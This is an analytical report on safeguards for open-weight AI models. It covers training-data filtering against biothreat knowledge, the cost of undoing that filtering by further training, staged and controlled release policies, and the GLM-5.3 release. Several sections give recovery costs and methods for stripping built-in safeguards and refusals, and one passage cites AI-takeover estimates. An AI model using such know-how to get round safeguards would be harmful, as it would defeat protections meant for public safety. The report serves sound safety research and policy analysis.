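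2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in, which cleared about 92 per cent of the main training set.
3. A small classifier, which is a model trained to sort text, read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each was to contain target material. It had learned from about 198,000 labelled examples.
4. The researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest, repeating some text so that every model saw the same amount.

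The keyword search takes little computing power and sorts most of the data, so the classifier needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and removes everything the keyword search flags.

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on filtered data and one on all of it. They saw no overall loss from filtering on general tests outside biology. On biothreat questions that did not list possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Circuit breaking worked roughly as well as filtering before anyone tampered with the models, and slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

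The researchers attacked their own models by training them further on text from the target topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The best safeguards added after initial training failed more than ten times sooner.

This is less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such training run would cost about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for very little money. They think the training material is harder to get, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker might manage with a much cruder dataset,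 though, and the researchers say that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on a dataset relates to how well it works.

Undoing filtering therefore takes skill and training material more than money. Filtering could stop an opportunist who would download a model with its refusals removed but could not assemble a specialist training set. It would do much less against a group with its own biologists. As with refusals, the protection lasts only until one capable person undoes it and posts the retrained model.

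### When a user supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

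This matters because many people now use models with a search tool attached. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is fair for looking up a fact, but a novice may need a model to explain a difficult paper or connect it with four others. The test doesn't measure how well a filtered model could do this, because the researchers deliberately wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. A model without the background knowledge may struggle with harder material, as a person would.

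WMDP-Bio also tests only factual knowledge. A model's ability to work out why an experiment failed may depend on ordinary laboratory knowledge that no sensible filter would remove.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the target topics, expecting this to make the truth harder to learn later. At best, this slowed further training slightly, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

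### Larger models and later tests

Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Whether filtering works at that size depends on how much worse it makes a model at the withheld subject and how much work is needed to undo that effect.

The evidence on the first is encouraging. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering weakened the larger ones more. Their best filter removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. On medical text, the largest model trained this way did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole documents removed, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters,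 using scientific papers on virology and other sensitive subjects.

Undoing a filter does not clearly become harder in the same way. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the stand-in and measured how much medical text a filtered model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with 113 million parameters needed 0.13 million tokens, and one with about a billion needed 0.10 million. Each token takes more compute to process in the larger model, but the amount of text needed did not grow.

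That figure is about 3,000 times smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, and much of the difference probably comes from how each study measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model, which may require learning little more than the articles' vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer specialist questions. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models were also much smaller, so there was less medical knowledge to regain. A developer who says that a safeguard "resists 300 million tokens" should therefore say what the model still could not do after that training.

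Glarou and Jaggi's main result is that a developer can do better than filtering alone. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medical knowledge. At about a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to reach the same target, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text the model saw in training. On medical exam questions, the advantage over removing individual words and phrases also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

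The encouraging trend could still reverse in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a handful that a user supplies. They call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. There is some evidence for their concern from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model, which still solved most of the problems on one cyber test even though Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from its training set. However, cyber skills overlap with ordinary programming, so they may be harder to withhold than specialised facts about viruses.

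Undoing a safeguard in a model's weights never has to cost more than training an equally capable model from scratch. Both costs fall as computing gets cheaper, while the published weights stay the same. Developers should therefore expect filtering the training data only to delay misuse, and should estimate how long it would delay different kinds of actors.

### Specialised biological models

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein or designing new proteins. Most are much smaller than leading chatbots, and developers usually publish their weights. The concern is that they could help an expert design a more dangerous virus, not that they would teach a novice how to work in a laboratory.

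Filtering the training data is the usual safeguard here. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including people, other animals and plants). ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the data for their protein model. Two studies have examined how well such filtering holds up.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They used it to measure how well a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and how deadly a virus is. In an October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models using the ESM-2 design, some with viral data and some without.

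| | Evo 2 in BioRiskEval | ESM-2 models in the October 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 billion parameters | 8 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Material left out | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Several sets, the widest covering all viral proteins and their close relatives |
| Standard for full recovery | A different model, ESM 2, trained without a filter | An otherwise identical model trained without a filter |
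| Largest reported recovery cost | About 29 hours on one H100 chip | 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip |

Wei and colleagues found that further training raised Evo 2's score for predicting the effects of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to ESM 2's. The score measures how well the model's ranking of mutations matches laboratory results, with 0 meaning no match and 1 a perfect one. They also got a score of about 0.16 without further training, by reading the model's internal activity instead of its ordinary output. This suggests that Evo 2 had learned useful information about viruses from the rest of its data.

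Maiwald and colleagues found a clearer effect from filtering. Their filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at viral proteins but about as good at predicting other sequences. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size, and for predicting mutations it was statistically reliable only at 650 million parameters and above. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral score improved by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, both versions improved by about 0.23.

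But undoing the filter cost less than $80 even in the most expensive case, the model with 3 billion parameters. At the same price per hour, the 29 hours that Wei and colleagues used would cost about $116. The two studies therefore largely agree that filtering these models doesn't stop someone with the right data, some technical skill and a small budget, though they differ on whether filtering removes much in the first place.

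Several things could explain that difference. Evo 2's filter was narrower, so the model could learn from viruses that infect bacteria, whereas the strictest filter in the later study excluded all viruses. The studies also used different comparison models. Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2, so they could not measure how much capability filtering had removed. They used ESM 2, which is relatively poor at viral proteins, so matching it does not prove that Evo 2 had recovered all the capability of an unfiltered version. Maiwald and colleagues could measure the loss directly because they had unfiltered models that were otherwise identical.

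The effect of filtering also depends on how closely the remaining data is related to the withheld viruses. In BioRiskEval, a little training on related species was enough for Evo 2 to predict a withheld species of virus about as well as the harmless sequences in its original training data. Training on more distant relatives helped much less. After 1,000 steps, the model's error on one withheld group had fallen by about a fifth, and its error on another had not improved significantly even after 2,000. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that leaving out some families of virus had little effect on the others. Filtering out one notorious species but keeping its close relatives therefore probably achieves very little.

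Safeguards may eventually be more expensive to undo in larger models. The cost of recovery in the protein models rose from roughly $14 at 650 million parameters to between $47 and $79 at 3 billion, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that trend continued, recovery in a protein model a hundred times larger would cost several thousand dollars. This would deter some people, but hardly a laboratory that could afford to make and test the resulting virus. The estimate also rests on only one training run per model.

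Neither study shows that the recovered models would be useful for a weapon. Wei and colleagues describe Evo 2's scores as modest and not readily exploitable, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no test yet links such scores to biological risk. The results do matter for tamper resistance. A filtered chatbot might be protected by the scarcity of the material needed to restore what was filtered out, but a biological model has little such protection because most viral sequences are already public. Filtering the model protects more if somebody also controls access to the most dangerous data.

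### Lost biology, mistakes and bad timing

The harmless documents a filter may remove by mistake are a much bigger drawback than the computing it needs. Suppose a training set has 500 million documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would miss 1,000 hazardous documents and remove about 10 million harmless ones. Many of the harmless documents removed would be about medicine and biology, because those most resemble the hazardous ones.

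In the final phase of training for *Deep Ignorance*, the strict keyword filter alone removed 9.4 per cent of documents. Adding the classifier, which passed almost half of the documents the keywords flagged, reduced this to 5.0 per cent. A developer in a hurry could use keywords alone and get a similar score on biothreat tests, but people who study infectious diseases would bear much of the loss.

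Finer filters reduce this damage. Rathi and Radford found that removing words and phrases weakened their models' medical knowledge as much as removing whole documents did, and harmed their knowledge of biology less, though still slightly. Even a small increase in the labeling error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but then loses more harmless material.

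Users may also get bad answers instead of no answer. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and others gave fluent but false medical advice. A developer would want such a model to decline these questions, and the type of filter affects how easily it learns to do so. Models trained on data with medical words removed learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of unfiltered models, without refusing much else. Models trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

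Timing may be the most awkward drawback. A developer has to decide what to leave out of the training data before anyone can test the model, when the dangerous topics may not be obvious. If worst-case tests later show that the finished model is too helpful, the developer has to retrain it, keep it hosted, or fall back on the weaker methods that work after training. A developer that has already spent a large sum on the model will be tempted to choose the weaker methods.

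Adding knowledge to a model is easier than removing it, which suggests that developers should build the restricted version first. Rathi and Radford propose training a model on filtered data, then teaching a second version the withheld material for trusted users. Roland and colleagues go further with a training method that directs what the model learns about a subject such as virology into a small removable module. The developer could publish the weights without that module and offer the complete model to vetted scientists through a hosted service.

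One training run then replaces several. In an experiment with five versions of a model, the method took a fifth as much computation as training a filtered model for each. It also worked much better than filtering when many sensitive documents were unlabeled. The published version resisted further training about as well as a filtered model, but Roland and colleagues tested only about half a million tokens of such training and expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover part of what they removed. Scientists who need the model's virology knowledge would also have to use a hosted version, so the arrangement preserves legitimate research but not all the freedoms of open weights.

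### What developers can share

Filtering requires much more expertise to set up than to run. Somebody has to define the target, label examples, train a classifier and check that the resulting model lacks the targeted knowledge. Once that work is public, other developers can reuse much of it. The filter is then a best-shot good, since everyone can use the best one published, but its protection still depends on each developer using it.

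Much of the relevant experience is currently private. Rathi and Radford say that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what such companies had disclosed and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how, how much, or how it had judged the results, so smaller developers can't copy these safeguards from the published descriptions.

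The published studies show how much researchers can share, and where they have stopped:

| What a developer could share | What it saves others | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and results | Trial and error | How little it costs to undo a safeguard |
| Filtering software and classifiers | Engineering and expert labelling | A tool that could also help someone find hazardous documents |
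| Test questions | Writing and checking new ones | Sensitive topics, or answers that a developer could train a model to give |
| Matching filtered and unfiltered models | Expensive training runs for researchers | Little, if both models are weak |
| The removed documents | Some labelling work | A ready-made collection of the withheld material |

O'Brien and colleagues published their code and their models, which were weaker than other open models of the same size, but withheld the documents they had removed. They believe an attacker's main difficulty is collecting good material, so publishing the collection would have undermined the safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues were more cautious and withheld their models, their filtered and removed data, and the code for further training, even though all the sequences came from public sources. Wei and colleagues released their tests, reasoning that the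 data and software they used were already public.

Studies that use medicine as a stand-in avoid most of this problem. Glarou and Jaggi could publish their code without helping anyone make a weapon. Other developers can apply the method to their own lists of hazardous topics, but outsiders can't tell how well it works on those topics unless the developer, or a reviewer with access, repeats the test.

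Shared filters need adapting as well. A keyword list drawn from English papers will miss the same facts in Chinese or Russian, and a classifier trained on journal articles may miss them in a forum post. If every developer copied one filter, they would all have the same gaps. Sharing the method for building a filter and examples of its mistakes would be more useful than sharing the finished filter.

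Developers could instead share a filtered training set, which requires the least effort from whoever uses it. But *Position* (2026), an essay on how safety techniques can serve censorship, points out that altered public data can influence other people's models without their developers' knowledge. The tools that remove facts about dangerous viruses could also remove references to an embarrassing historical event. Publishers of filtered datasets should therefore state which categories they removed, why they removed them and how much text was lost. They can do this without listing the documents.

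Outsiders also need a way to check that description. A government institute or another trusted body could privately examine a sample of the removed material and report whether it matches. The same body could run a sensitive classifier on a developer's training data and return only the classifier's decisions. A small laboratory would then benefit from expert labelling without receiving a guide to what the experts consider most dangerous.

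## Deciding whether, when and in what form to release

Safeguards built into a model's weights delay some people much longer than others, and a capable group can undo any of them. A developer therefore still has to decide whether to publish a finished model, when to publish it, and who should get it first. There are several options between keeping the weights private and posting them for anyone to download.

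### From private servers to public files

| Form of release | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer | Filter, monitor, repair and withdraw the model |
| Vetted hosted access | The developer | All of that, and limit the riskiest functions to approved users |
| Defender-first window | The developer and perhaps selected defenders, then everyone | Postpone or cancel publication until the window closes |
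| Controlled download | Approved users | Turn away new applicants and enforce a contract |
| Full release with default safeguards | Anyone | Nothing to existing copies, though refusals may put off casual misusers |
| Full release without default safeguards | Anyone | Nothing to existing copies |

A controlled download looks like a compromise because it gives the weights to researchers but not to strangers. Hugging Face already has the tools for it. On its demonstration page *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, visitors must log in and accept conditions, and then someone reviews each request by hand.

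A single leak turns a controlled download into a full release. If each of 20 approved users has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent. With 200 users, it is 87 per cent. This form suits a few organisations with good security much better than a whole research community.

Developers can also release different versions of a model in different forms. For example, they can host the most capable version and publish the weights of a smaller one, or of one that was never trained on virology.

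### Why irreversibility matters

A developer who hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but can't take them back once they are published. Waiting is valuable because it keeps both options open while the developer learns more.

For example, a developer might think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Publishing it would bring 1 unit of benefit a month, but a dangerous model would eventually cause 200 units of harm, so publishing today carries an expected harm of 20 units. If three more months of testing would catch four out of five dangerous models, it would reduce the expected harm to 4 units. The developer would give up 3 units of benefit to avoid 16 units of expected harm.

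Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it. In this example, the tests must catch at least 15 per cent of dangerous models to justify the delay. A developer who waits three months without testing loses 3 units and gains no information.

The same developer might reasonably host the model immediately, because it could withdraw the model if signs of danger appeared and avoid much of the harm. The evidence about the model can therefore be good enough to justify hosting it but not publishing its weights.

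Hosting can also cause lasting losses. An intruder could compromise the provider, a government could take control of it, or a failure could cut off everyone who depends on it. These are reasons to count irreversible losses from both hosting a model and releasing its weights, but they don't make the two equal, since people can usually replace a failed provider.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

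In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the harm from open-weight models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, a capability Anthropic could not rule out for Claude Opus 4. He estimated about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if every model this capable were hosted and had strong safeguards.

An expected number of deaths is an average over possible futures, and in most of these futures there would be no additional pandemic. Greenblatt's total comes mostly from a small chance of something like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought that open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent. But 0.1 per cent of 30 million is 30,000, so a total of 100,000 needs a higher probability, a deadlier pandemic, or some of each:

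| Added chance of a pandemic each year | Average deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.33 per cent | 30 million | 100,000 |
| 0.2 per cent | 50 million | 100,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 million | 100,000 |

"Somewhat more than 0.1 per cent" is unlikely to mean as much as 0.33 per cent, so Greenblatt was probably considering deadlier outcomes as well. He says that a few extreme pandemics account for much of the average, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire others. But he didn't show the calculation and described the result as quite uncertain, so it is more useful as an indication of scale than as a figure in a cost-benefit analysis.

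The estimate covers a whole class of releases, not one model. Because of the baseline problem, the first open-weight model at this level might cause most of the increase and the tenth very little. The estimate also applies only to models that have reached the level. Greenblatt put the chance that OpenAI's o3 had done so at perhaps 35 per cent, assuming that testing had brought out its full abilities. On that view, releasing the weights of a model like o3 would have caused about 35,000 expected deaths a year, not 100,000. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found a modest and uncertain benefit to novices. That is no strong reason to raise the 35 per cent, and the trial was too small to justify lowering it much.

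A reader objected that terrorists don't behave as the estimate requires. The security writer Bruce Schneier ran a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply, and people submitted many. Hardly anyone has tried them, which suggests that few people both want to kill as many as possible and can organise it.

Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially, but thought that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough for his figures. The arithmetic only partly supports him. To add 0.33 per cent a year with ten serious attempts annually, the model would have to raise each one's chance of starting a pandemic by about 1 in 3,000. With one serious attempt a decade, it would have to raise that chance by about 1 in 30, which would be a very large effect for a model that can't supply a laboratory. Nobody knows how many serious attackers there are, and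 that number matters as much here as anything testers can measure about the model.

### His case for tolerating the harm

If a life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year amount to an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that releasing a model's weights would bring ordinary benefits that large beyond those of offering the same model behind a provider's safeguards. On this comparison alone, he would have called such releases harmful.

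Greenblatt nevertheless thought the benefits of open weights probably outweighed the deaths, because he was more worried about people later losing control of far more capable AI systems. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain models, study models that don't refuse requests, and examine how models work internally. They also let the public see what AI can do. He expected the research and the public awareness to reduce the risk of losing control.

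This argument depends heavily on the size of that danger. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. If a year of open releases reduced this expected toll by one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.1 per cent of humanity would need a reduction of one part in 80, which is much harder to believe.

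Such a small threshold also makes the argument fragile. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could help outsiders advance AI generally, which he thought was probably bad. If the releases increased the danger on net by one part in 16,000, they would cause twice as many deaths as the biological estimate alone. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open weights help or hurt on balance.

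Another critic questioned whether the research benefit existed, arguing that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, V3 and R1, and mostly worked with smaller ones of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. On this view, developers could preserve most of the benefit by releasing only small models, until those could also help with weapons. Filtering virology out of small models would also lose developers less business, because customers who want that knowledge would use a large model anyway.

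Greenblatt conceded that further open releases might matter very little for safety research, but replied that researchers did use models of 70 billion parameters and would use larger ones as the tools improved. Since then, the largest open-weight models have become harder for a university laboratory to run. Kimi K3, for which 64 chips are recommended, supports the critic's point more than Greenblatt's. Companies could also give outside researchers deeper access to hosted models, which Greenblatt said would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights.

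He decided not to campaign for such releases, because they would lead to many deaths for an uncertain gain and the same effort would do more good in other causes. He also advised people who share his priorities not to campaign against them, because the releases probably helped on balance and open weights are popular enough that opposing them would use up a lot of political capital. He was not persuaded that people should oppose early releases simply to set a precedent for later ones.

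Greenblatt wrote that it would be aggressive for a company to release such a model unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. He wanted companies to filter virology data out of the training set, test properly, keep their existing promises, and support checks on DNA orders. He also expected open weights to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or accelerate the development of new biological weapons.

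### Whom a delay actually delays

Greenblatt's estimate mostly concerns amateurs. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares what a release gives to several groups. Its central idea is that withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something similar. A state agency might steal the weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a model released abroad. A volunteer who maintains software may have none of these options, so a restriction meant for the agency could delay the volunteer longer than the agency.

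Commey divides users into sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries, and defenders spread across many organisations. He compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, immediate release with default safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions.

In the paper's mathematical model of restriction, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. The probability that a group with rate λ still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 a year for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years respectively.

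Publication helps a group only to the extent that it would otherwise have gone without. If the model would be equally useful to everyone, the share of its capability that publication adds for each group is therefore e^(−λt):

| Time since the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62 per cent | 70 per cent | 100 per cent |
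| 1 year | 39 per cent | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 2 years | 15 per cent | 25 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 5 years | 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 100 per cent |

After two years, 85 per cent of sophisticated adversaries would have found a substitute anyway, so publication adds only 15 per cent of the full capability, while defenders gain 25 per cent. On these assumptions, Commey is right that withholding hurts defenders more than it hurts sophisticated adversaries.

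But opportunists gain far more than either. Restricting the model denies them nearly everything it offers until an unguarded equivalent appears. In practice, they would get less than the full benefit from a model too large for them to run, at least until somebody publishes a smaller version or hosts the original carelessly.

Whether publication is worthwhile depends on what each group does with the capability it gains. Suppose one unit of capability lets a sophisticated adversary do one unit of harm and lets defenders prevent one unit. After two years, publication then prevents 0.25 units of harm and adds 0.15. If opportunists, who are less skilled, would as a group do a tenth as much harm with the full capability as sophisticated adversaries, they add another 0.10, which cancels the net benefit even before any penalty for irreversibility. If the model were 1.65 times as useful for attack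 as for defence, adversaries would gain as much from publication as defenders after two years, even though adversaries find substitutes faster.

### How assumptions change the ranking

To compare the four policies, Commey adds the general benefits of access, the harm from opportunistic misuse, and a one-time penalty for releasing weights that nobody can withdraw. The welfare scores have no natural unit, so only their order and the gaps between them are meaningful.

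| Policy | Score with the baseline assumptions | Share of 2,048 sets of assumptions in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3 per cent |
| Immediate release with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6 per cent |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3 per cent |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8 per cent |

The shares come from varying thirteen assumptions at once, and Commey warns that they aren't probabilities. They depend heavily on how widely the assumptions vary. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of cases when the ranges are narrow and 32.3 per cent when they are wide. The best window in the baseline, 1.72 years, is not a recommended length either, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

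Whether controlled access is best depends heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse, and about as much on assumptions about the general benefits of openness. Controlled access is best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2 per cent in the highest. As the assumed benefits of openness rise from the bottom quarter of their range to the top, the share of cases in which controlled access is best falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent.

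The ranking of the two immediate releases is more stable. In the baseline, default safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13 per cent less effective. At those values, safeguards are worth including even though experts can remove them. To justify leaving them out, a developer would need evidence that they deter much less misuse or hinder defenders much more.

The model discounts the future by 35 per cent a year and keeps that rate fixed in every test, which may make open release look safer than it is. At that rate, harm ten years from now counts for 3 per cent as much as the same harm today. Some discount makes sense, because older AI models matter less once better ones are available. But a model file that stays in circulation for decades can contribute to a pandemic at any time, and later deaths would be just as serious as earlier ones.

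### Whether biological defence works like cybersecurity

The paper's evidence about how AI models help attackers and defenders comes from cybersecurity, where defenders can find and fix flaws using the same model as attackers. A defender-first window lets the right defenders do this before attackers have the model.

A second mathematical study, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), gives this advantage more weight. It models a race over software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a repair, publish it, and wait for users to install it. If both sides get the same AI model at once, the defender still has more steps to complete. Giving it to the defender first creates a gap in capability in the defender's favor, and in the study's results this does more good than releasing the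 model immediately or withholding it from both sides.

Their estimates of what AI adds to each step come from a panel of language models, so they are weak evidence about how long a window should be. A real case supports the idea better. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

A head start protects people only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey gives the probability of this as μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)), where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. The baseline μ is 2.5 per year, so defenders need about five months on average. The last column of the following table keeps λ at 0.95 but assumes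 that defenders need five years, as they might for a new vaccine.

| Length of window | Defenders need about five months | Defenders need five years |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9 per cent | Under 1 per cent |
| Three months | 42 per cent | 4 per cent |
| One year | 70 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Two years | 72 per cent | 16 per cent |

Lengthening the defender-first window soon stops helping, because attackers have found substitutes by then. The speed of defence matters more, and biological defence is usually slow. A new vaccine needs trials, factories, and people willing to take it. But some biological defences can be updated quickly, like software. A company that makes DNA could use a new model to find orders that its screening misses and update its software within weeks. In biology, a defender-first window would do the most good if organisations like these got access first.

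The case for eventually publishing everything is also weaker in biology. In cybersecurity, thousands of maintainers know their own programs, and no provider could easily vet them all. When Hugging Face was under attack, its staff also needed a model that would read real attack commands without refusing. Vaccine laboratories and companies that make DNA are fewer and easier to identify, so providers could vet and give hosted access to a larger share of the people whose work needs advanced virology. Hospitals may need to run a model on their own machines to protect patient records, but hardly any of that work requires knowing how to alter a virus.

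Slower defence reduces the value of a window, and immediate release also looks worse if extra defenders add less protection. Commey found that release with safeguards is best in 60.4 per cent of cases where extra defenders add the most, but in only 26.8 per cent where they add the least. A single success by an opportunist could also do far more damage than an ordinary cyberattack. The framework therefore points towards controlled access, or publishing a version without the dangerous knowledge, for a model that could substantially help amateurs with biology. It gives much less reason to restrict a model that would help only state programmes, because they could probably find a substitute.

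Commey suggests ending a window based on results, such as tested repairs and the number of systems protected, instead of on a set date. Biological reviewers could do the same. A developer might promise to publish only after DNA makers had tested their screening against the model and fixed the gaps, and might reconsider if a comparable foreign model appeared first. The promise would be hard to keep if competitors were about to publish, since waiting would put the developer at a disadvantage while everyone benefited.

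### Green, yellow and red zones

Developers need a procedure they can apply without first agreeing on every number. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones. Developers choose a zone by weighing together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could cope. The framework sets no numerical cut-off, so two reviewers could place the same model in different zones.

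| Zone | What the framework recommends | A biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full release, with documentation and monitoring through whatever channels exist | Even after extra training, the model helps no more than unguarded models that the same people can already run |
| Yellow | Restricted or staged release, such as hosting, access for vetted researchers or controlled download | The modified model does well on hard laboratory questions, but nobody knows whether novices could use its help |
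| Red | Suspend release until a new evaluation | Trials show that amateurs with the model can complete dangerous work they previously could not |

The examples in the last column are illustrative, but they follow the framework's rule that a model belongs in the green zone only if the risk from modified copies is also acceptable. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and stress that ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has modified. A developer therefore can't put a model in the green zone just because most people lack the skill to modify it.

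The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Its usual protections work only on a hosted service, so a staged release that ends in publishing the weights just delays the loss of those protections. The last stage is justified only if something has changed since the first. For example, tests may have shown that the model belongs in the green zone, defenders may have closed the gaps it exposed, or the developer may have removed the dangerous capability. If nothing has changed, the model should stay in one of the restricted forms.

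A model can also change zone after publication, as people find better ways to use it. By then the developer can no longer withdraw it, so the framework can recommend only measures by others, such as platforms taking down copies. A developer who is unsure whether a model is green or yellow should therefore treat it as yellow. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open weights than for hosted models, largely because evaluators can mistake a fragile safeguard for a durable one.

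They also ask developers to retest a model after any material change to its data, later training, tools or form of release. Z.AI's experience in August 2026 shows why this matters.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had already published. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), every gain came from later training, and cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. On another test of exploitation, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

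Z.AI therefore delayed releasing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the delay would last two weeks while the company tested and strengthened its controls. Tse and colleagues, who wrote the framework with three co-authors from Z.AI, describe a release in three stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access through its service, and it published the full weights once it had completed its safety evaluations and preparations.

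 This is in effect the company's own account, and it doesn't say what the evaluations found.

Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen also report that Z.AI planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying open weights. Z.AI also launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Some defensive work had evidently begun before the announcement.

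The delay was short. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI released the weights on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement and three days before its deadline, although DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two full weeks of evaluation. Moonshot had also taken eleven days to publish Kimi K3's weights after announcing the model, but did not present the delay as a safety measure. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 took 264 days. At the baseline rates in Commey's model, a typical defender has about a 7 per cent chance of finishing within eleven days, though one who started earlier would have a better chance.

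Publication also undid much of the vetting. Z.AI can still check who uses the sensitive functions on its own servers, but anyone with the hardware can now run the model elsewhere and remove its refusals. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require registration for their most capable cyber models. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* shows no approval step and 442,064 downloads. Many of those may be repeat or automated, but there are far too many copies for anyone to recall. The model card also links to 37 compressed versions, which generally need less hardware.

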